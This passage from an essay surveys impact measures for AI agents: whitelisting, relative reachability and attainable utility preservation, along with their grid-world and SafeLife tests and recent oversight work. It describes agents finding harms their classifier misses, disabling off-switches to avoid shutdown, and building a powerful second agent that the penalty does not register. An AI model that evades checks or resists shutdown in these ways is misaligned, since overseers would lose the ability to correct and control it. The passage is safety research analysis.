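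These figures probably overstate the problem for whitelisting. Most of the mistakes came from models giving the same answer for both frames, but a whitelist penalty depends on how far the probabilities move, even if the most likely answer stays the same. Ukai and colleagues compared one model's probabilities across the two frames, and this comparison gave the right answer in 73.76% of cases, where guessing would give 50%. The probabilities therefore contained some information about the change that the model's answers did not, but not enough for a dependable safeguard.

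In *OODBench*, Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026) asked ten models whether common objects were present in images where the objects looked odd or had little to do with the rest of the scene. Most of the models were 20% to 30% less accurate on the harder images than on ordinary ones, partly because the researchers had picked images that two other models had trouble with. The kind of error matters more for whitelisting than the size of the drop. Several models were much more likely to overlook an object that was there, and asking three of the models to reason step by step improved their accuracy on the hard images without helping them find more of the objects. If an agent never notices a vase, it has no belief about the vase to change, so whitelisting doesn't penalize the agent for breaking it.

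Both tests used models that are now well behind the best available, and newer ones may do much better. But size alone may not be enough. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) tested similar models on degraded images and found that robustness did not depend simply on the number of parameters.

### How an optimiser finds the gap

Classifier errors seemed fairly harmless in Turner's grid-world test, where they mostly made the agent miss its goal, but the simulation drew them at random, whatever the agent was doing. A real classifier's errors depend on the lighting, the angle and the object, so some plans cause more of them than others. Suppose there are 100 equally quick ways to cross a room, all of which break the vase, and the classifier registers the breakage in 99 of them. An agent that searches for the highest score will choose the remaining one. The classifier then fails to protect the vase even though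 it is right about 99% of the plans, and the agent needn't intend to deceive anybody.

This is an instance of Yudkowsky's nearest unblocked strategy problem. A whitelisting agent can choose a harm that its classifier misses, much as an agent with a blacklist can choose a harmful plan just outside the ban. The claim that an incomplete whitelist leads at worst to missed opportunities therefore holds only for harms that the classifier registers as transitions. A better classifier misses fewer harms, but a stronger planner is better at finding the ones it still misses.

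A defender of whitelisting could answer that the penalty depends on the agent's own beliefs. If an agent is clever enough to pick the one route on which the classifier misses the breakage, it presumably knows that the vase will break, and the penalty should reflect that knowledge. This is a good answer if designers can read everything the agent knows. It doesn't help if the penalty is computed only from a separate classifier's output, or if the agent learned the route by trial and error and has no belief about the vase. So misclassification leads back to Shah's doubt about whether anyone can locate an AI's ontology.

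Turner came to share much of this worry. In a discussion with Krakovna under the follow-up post on clinginess, Turner wrote that an intelligent agent could probably optimise hard and still avoid penalties, through permitted transitions or "technicalities re: object recognition". Turner suspected that an ideal solution would have far fewer parameters, if any.

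## Attainable utility preservation: measuring impact without naming objects

Turner moved on from whitelisting within about three months, citing clinginess rather than any trouble with ontologies. In *Towards a New Impact Measure* (September 2018), Turner recalled that the trade-off between clinginess and manipulation had looked like strong evidence that no simple idea lay behind the word "impact". Turner now thought there was such an idea, and that the mistake had been to think about "effects on the world" at all.

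Turner had discussed ontology separately, in a list of requirements for impact measures posted shortly before. Turner wrote that a measure "should be ontology-invariant", meaning that an agent that described the world differently, but did the same things with the same results, should calculate roughly the same impact. As an example of a measure that fails this test, Turner gave one based on changes in object identities, which is how a whitelist works. In 2020 Turner stopped endorsing the list as a way of grading impact measures, but by then had repeated the point about objects more forcefully.

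In *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact* (TurnTrout, 2019), Turner called it "totally wrong" to assume that impact is mainly about how the world changes. A $20,000 bonus feels just as important to someone who has forgotten what everything is made of. Jumbling up unreachable stars is a huge change, but it matters to no one. Turner also asked readers for events that a rule about object identities would misjudge, and offered losing your keys and being locked in a room as examples. Turner proposed instead that an event has an impact on someone when it changes how well they can get what they want.

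These examples are persuasive about how people judge impact, but a machine may still have to divide up the world before it can work out what it can get. Turner did set a condition: "Your ontology can't be ridiculous". Any ontology that can represent what you care about meets this condition, but one that treats everything as a single state does not.

In June 2018, Krakovna and colleagues had already partly removed the need to name objects with a measure called relative reachability. It compares how easily the agent could still reach each possible state of the world with how easily it could in the baseline, then averages the losses. In a toy world of 100 states, all within reach and half with the vase whole, breaking the vase puts 50 states out of reach, so the penalty is 0.5. The designer doesn't have to name the vase, but must still decide which arrangements of particles count as the same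 state, because an agent can never restore the exact arrangement in a room. Turner objected that relative reachability therefore "isn't ontology-agnostic".

### How AUP calculates the penalty

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) keeps track of goals instead of states. The designer gives the agent some auxiliary rewards, which are reward functions other than the one for its task. The agent doesn't pursue them. It only estimates, for each one, how many points it could collect from now on if it tried its best, and it pays a penalty when an action changes that estimate. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, define the penalty for taking action *a* in state *s* as a sum over the auxiliary rewards:

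penalty(*s*, *a*) = Σ | *Qᵢ*(*s*, *a*) − *Qᵢ*(*s*, ∅) |

Here *Qᵢ* is the value the agent could attain on the *i*-th auxiliary reward, and ∅ stands for doing nothing. With *r* for the task reward and *β* again for the weight, the agent tries to score highly on

*r*(*s*, *a*) − *β* · penalty(*s*, *a*) / scale(*s*)

Suppose there are two auxiliary rewards, the scale is 1, the weight is 0.5, and breaking the vase is a shortcut that earns 1 extra point.

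| Action | Attainable values | Penalty | Extra task points | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | (10, 5) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Break the vase | (4, 5) | 6 | 1 | −2 |
| Walk round it | (10, 4.8) | 0.2 | 0 | −0.1 |

The agent chooses the route around the vase. The first auxiliary reward is evidently related to the vase, but nobody labelled the vase or told the agent that breaking it was bad.

The scale matters as much as the weight. Turner and colleagues usually set the scale to the sum of the attainable values after doing nothing, so that multiplying every auxiliary reward by ten does not change the penalty. In the example that sum is 15, so the agent would take the shortcut unless the designer raised the weight above about 2.6.

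AUP penalizes both gains and losses in ability, whereas relative reachability penalizes only losses. If people are about to switch the agent off, it will soon be unable to earn any auxiliary reward. Avoiding shutdown raises all its attainable values, so a measure that counts only losses does not penalize doing so. A commenter under the September post worried that penalizing gains could make the agent needlessly timid, because it can't tell whether the switch is an instruction from a supervisor or merely an obstacle.

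The agent compares each action with doing nothing at that same step, as in the earlier fix for offsetting, so it gains nothing by putting a rescued vase back on the belt. But once it has opened the front door, it is penalized for closing it to keep out the wind. This baseline is meant to leave people free to respond to what the agent does, and it treats the wind the same way. When Filan (2021) raised this problem in an interview for the AXRP podcast, Turner had no solution.

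Turner and colleagues argued that preserving the ability to pursue random goals can also protect what people want, because abilities tend to rise and fall together. Damaged factory equipment, for instance, hinders the production of every kind of widget it could have made. Turner told Filan that in 2019 there was no formal explanation for this, only intuitions, such as the idea that a dead agent can't achieve any goal.

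The measure also tracks the agent's abilities rather than those of the people around it. Filan pointed out that a broken vase seems bad because people can no longer put it on the table, not because the robot can't. Turner agreed that the robot's abilities were largely a convenient stand-in for people's, since designers know what actions a robot can take and would struggle to list a person's. If people can still correct the robot, and it can still do what they really want, they shouldn't have lost much. But the robot's abilities can differ from people's, for example if it can drink more coffee per minute than its owner.

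### Tests in grid worlds and in SafeLife

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five small grid worlds, each with a different side effect. The agent might shove a crate irretrievably into a corner, bump into a person, disable its off-switch, put a rescued vase back on a conveyor belt, or stop a pallet that was on its way to someone. By default they used 30 auxiliary rewards, each assigning every state a random number between 0 and 1. They also changed AUP's features one at a time to see which mattered.

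| Agent | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUP | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| AUP without look-ahead | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP compared with the starting state | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| AUP compared with never having acted | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| AUP counting only losses | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
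| Relative reachability | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |
| No penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |

The off-switch was the hardest test. Suppose the only auxiliary reward gives 1 point for every step the agent stays on, and the agent discounts later points slightly, so that staying on forever is worth 250. If the agent does nothing now, it can still disable the switch at the next step, so the difference between disabling it now and doing nothing is 1 point instead of 250 when compared one step ahead. The full version of AUP avoids this by simulating what happens if the agent keeps doing nothing up to the ninth step, but this requires a perfect model of the world.

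In the crate world, as few as five random auxiliary rewards were enough to discourage the side effect. The researchers would have expected to need an enormous number if the ability to pursue one goal were unrelated to the ability to pursue another. But they also expected relative reachability to pass all five tests if it used AUP's baseline and counted gains. The table is therefore better evidence for those two choices than for replacing states with goals.

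Grid worlds this small have only dozens of states. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) uses SafeLife, which has billions. SafeLife is based on Conway's Game of Life, where cells on a grid live or die depending on how many of their neighbours are alive, so a disturbance can keep spreading long after the agent has left. The agents earned points for creating grey cells in marked places or removing red ones. Green cells did not affect their task reward, and the researchers measured side effects by how much the final green patterns differed from what they would have been without the agent.

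A random number for each of billions of states would have been far too hard to learn from, so the researchers had the agent take 100,000 random steps and used what it saw to train an encoder, a network that here compressed each view into a single number. That number was the only auxiliary reward. The agent spent a million steps learning how much of this reward it could attain, then 3.9 million learning its task with the penalty in place.

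Compared with the same learning method without a penalty, AUP reduced side effects by 72% in the easiest cell-creating task, by 37% in a version with more green cells, and by about a quarter in the removal task. In a task where new living cells kept appearing at random, it reduced them by 61% and earned 11% more reward. A cruder penalty on any difference from the starting state prevented more side effects than AUP in two of the three tasks without randomly appearing cells, but it earned less reward there and usually none in the task with them.

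One auxiliary reward was enough to avoid many side effects, but far from all of them. Using four or eight made the results worse. The researchers didn't know why, and were surprised because more rewards had helped in the grid worlds.

### Where representation comes back in

Without the first auxiliary reward, the attainable value in the vase example is 5 whether the agent does nothing or breaks the vase, and 4.8 if it walks round. Breaking the vase then incurs no penalty and scores 1, while walking round scores −0.1. AUP protects a thing only if it makes a difference to some auxiliary reward, so the designer's choice of rewards partly determines what is protected, as the categories did for a whitelist.

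Turner acknowledged in *Towards a New Impact Measure* that near-term agents would need auxiliary rewards related to the things they should be careful about. Turner conjectured that an agent with rewards for cleaning and for stacking pallets would cross a factory floor fairly carefully. The designer has less to specify than with a whitelist, since a single reward for a clean floor covers spilled paint, oil and anything else that makes a mess. Turner hoped that a random set of rewards would be enough for advanced agents, because nearly every goal becomes harder with fewer resources.

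With suitable rewards, AUP handles several cases that a whitelist does not. An agent that wipes a hard drive can no longer do anything that requires the data, and an agent that throws a key down a drain can no longer open the door, although neither object has changed category. Whether the agent sees a floor or 400 tiles also makes no difference, provided it knows that it can't push a trolley across the hole.

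The only copy of a family's photographs is harder to protect, because losing it may not affect anything the agent could do. The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong raised a similar problem about a bucket of water. A measure that uses no information about human values can't distinguish water that has sentimental value to someone from water that doesn't. Designers could put that information into the auxiliary rewards, but they would have to know it or have the agent learn it.

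The state description matters too. In the grid worlds, a crate in a corner and a crate in the open were different states because the programmers had defined them that way. In SafeLife, the differences AUP could detect depended on the encoder. When Turner and colleagues replaced the encoder with a random projection, an arbitrary formula for reducing the view to one number, AUP prevented few side effects in three of the four tasks. In the fourth, where new cells kept appearing, it prevented 48% of them. So AUP can work with a representation that nobody fitted to the task, but not reliably.

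Finally, the agent has to estimate its attainable values correctly. If it doesn't recognise the half-wrapped vase in the dim cellar, it won't expect to lose anything by breaking the vase, so the penalty will again be close to zero. As with a whitelist, a strong planner will tend to find such gaps. Turner expected AUP to be less robust for less intelligent agents, which may not see how their abilities are connected.

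In Turner's idealised version of AUP, the auxiliary rewards include every computable function of what the agent does and observes. None of these functions has to be defined in terms of objects, so the claim that AUP is ontology-invariant has some basis. But no real agent can evaluate them all, and choosing a few makes the measure depend on an ontology again.

### Power that the penalty doesn't register

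AUP measures what the agent itself could achieve. Armstrong argued in *Appendix* that in many circumstances the agent could therefore build a second agent that becomes very powerful without triggering the penalty. Turner replied that getting the measure to track an agent's actual power was "the primary remaining open challenge in impact measurement", and thought it should be possible to define that power cleanly.

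In 2020 Turner proposed closing a related loophole by making the task reward the only auxiliary reward, so that the agent is penalised for becoming better at its own task. A critic answered that this version could not avoid ordinary side effects even in principle. Tests in SafeLife support the critic. The agent caused about as many side effects there as one without a penalty, because its ability to do the task had little to do with the green cells.

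By 2021 Turner was less excited about using impact measures to contain very advanced AI. Turner told Filan that even if researchers could reliably set how much impact an AI was allowed to have, competing firms would each be tempted to allow a little more. Turner had also come to doubt that giving an AI an objective to maximize was the right way to make it safe.

### What a penalty does during training

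A note now above the whitelisting post on Turner's website goes further and calls it a misconception that reward functions specify an agent's goals. On this view, reward during training strengthens whatever computations in the network led to the rewarded behaviour, and the finished system need not want reward or dislike penalties.

The case for each of Turner's measures assumes an agent that compares plans by their score, including the penalty. The AUP agents that planned ahead in the grid worlds did this, so the argument applies to them. The SafeLife agents instead acted on habits learned under a penalty. They did score lower on side effects, but the main comparison tested them on the levels they had trained on. In a separate series with a new level every episode, AUP still caused fewer side effects than training without a penalty, which suggests that the habits carried over to similar levels.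 Neither result shows how such an agent would behave in a very different environment, and the same doubt would apply to a network trained with a whitelist penalty.

### AUP in recent work

Designers can avoid relying on what training instils by applying the penalty each time a trained system chooses an action. Overman and Bayati do this in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (May 2026). They keep AUP's sum of absolute differences but replace the attainable values, which are hard to compute for a large language model, with scores from a group of overseers. An overseer can be a smaller model, a simple safety check or anything else that produces a number. The penalty for an action is the total amount by which its scores differ from those of a cautious default, such as doing nothing or deferring to a person.

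They also replace AUP's fixed weight with one that adjusts itself:

new weight = old weight + *η* · (loss − *α*)

The loss, between 0 and 1, measures how badly the last action turned out, *α* is the rate of bad outcomes the user will tolerate, and *η* sets the size of each adjustment. With *α* at 0.1 and *η* at 0.5, the weight rises by 0.45 after an outcome with a loss of 1 and falls by 0.05 after a harmless one. Overman and Bayati prove that, under certain conditions, the long-run rate of bad outcomes stays within the target. In their tests on coding tasks and text-based games, the rates were close to the targets.

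The proof relies on a large enough weight always sending the agent back to the default. But if every overseer gives a harmful action the same score as the default, the penalty is zero and no weight can make it larger. The overseers' scores now play the role of the auxiliary rewards, and a harm that changes none of them still goes unpenalized. The adjustment also depends on somebody noticing bad outcomes, because an unnoticed one counts as harmless and lowers the weight.

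AUP has a smaller part in Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, which is about agents that let people switch them off. Nayebi gives the agent five separate objectives in a strict order of priority. One is low impact, which Nayebi measures with a version of AUP based on the agent's beliefs, for settings where the agent can't observe everything. The others cover deference to people, keeping the off-switch accessible, truthfulness and the task itself.
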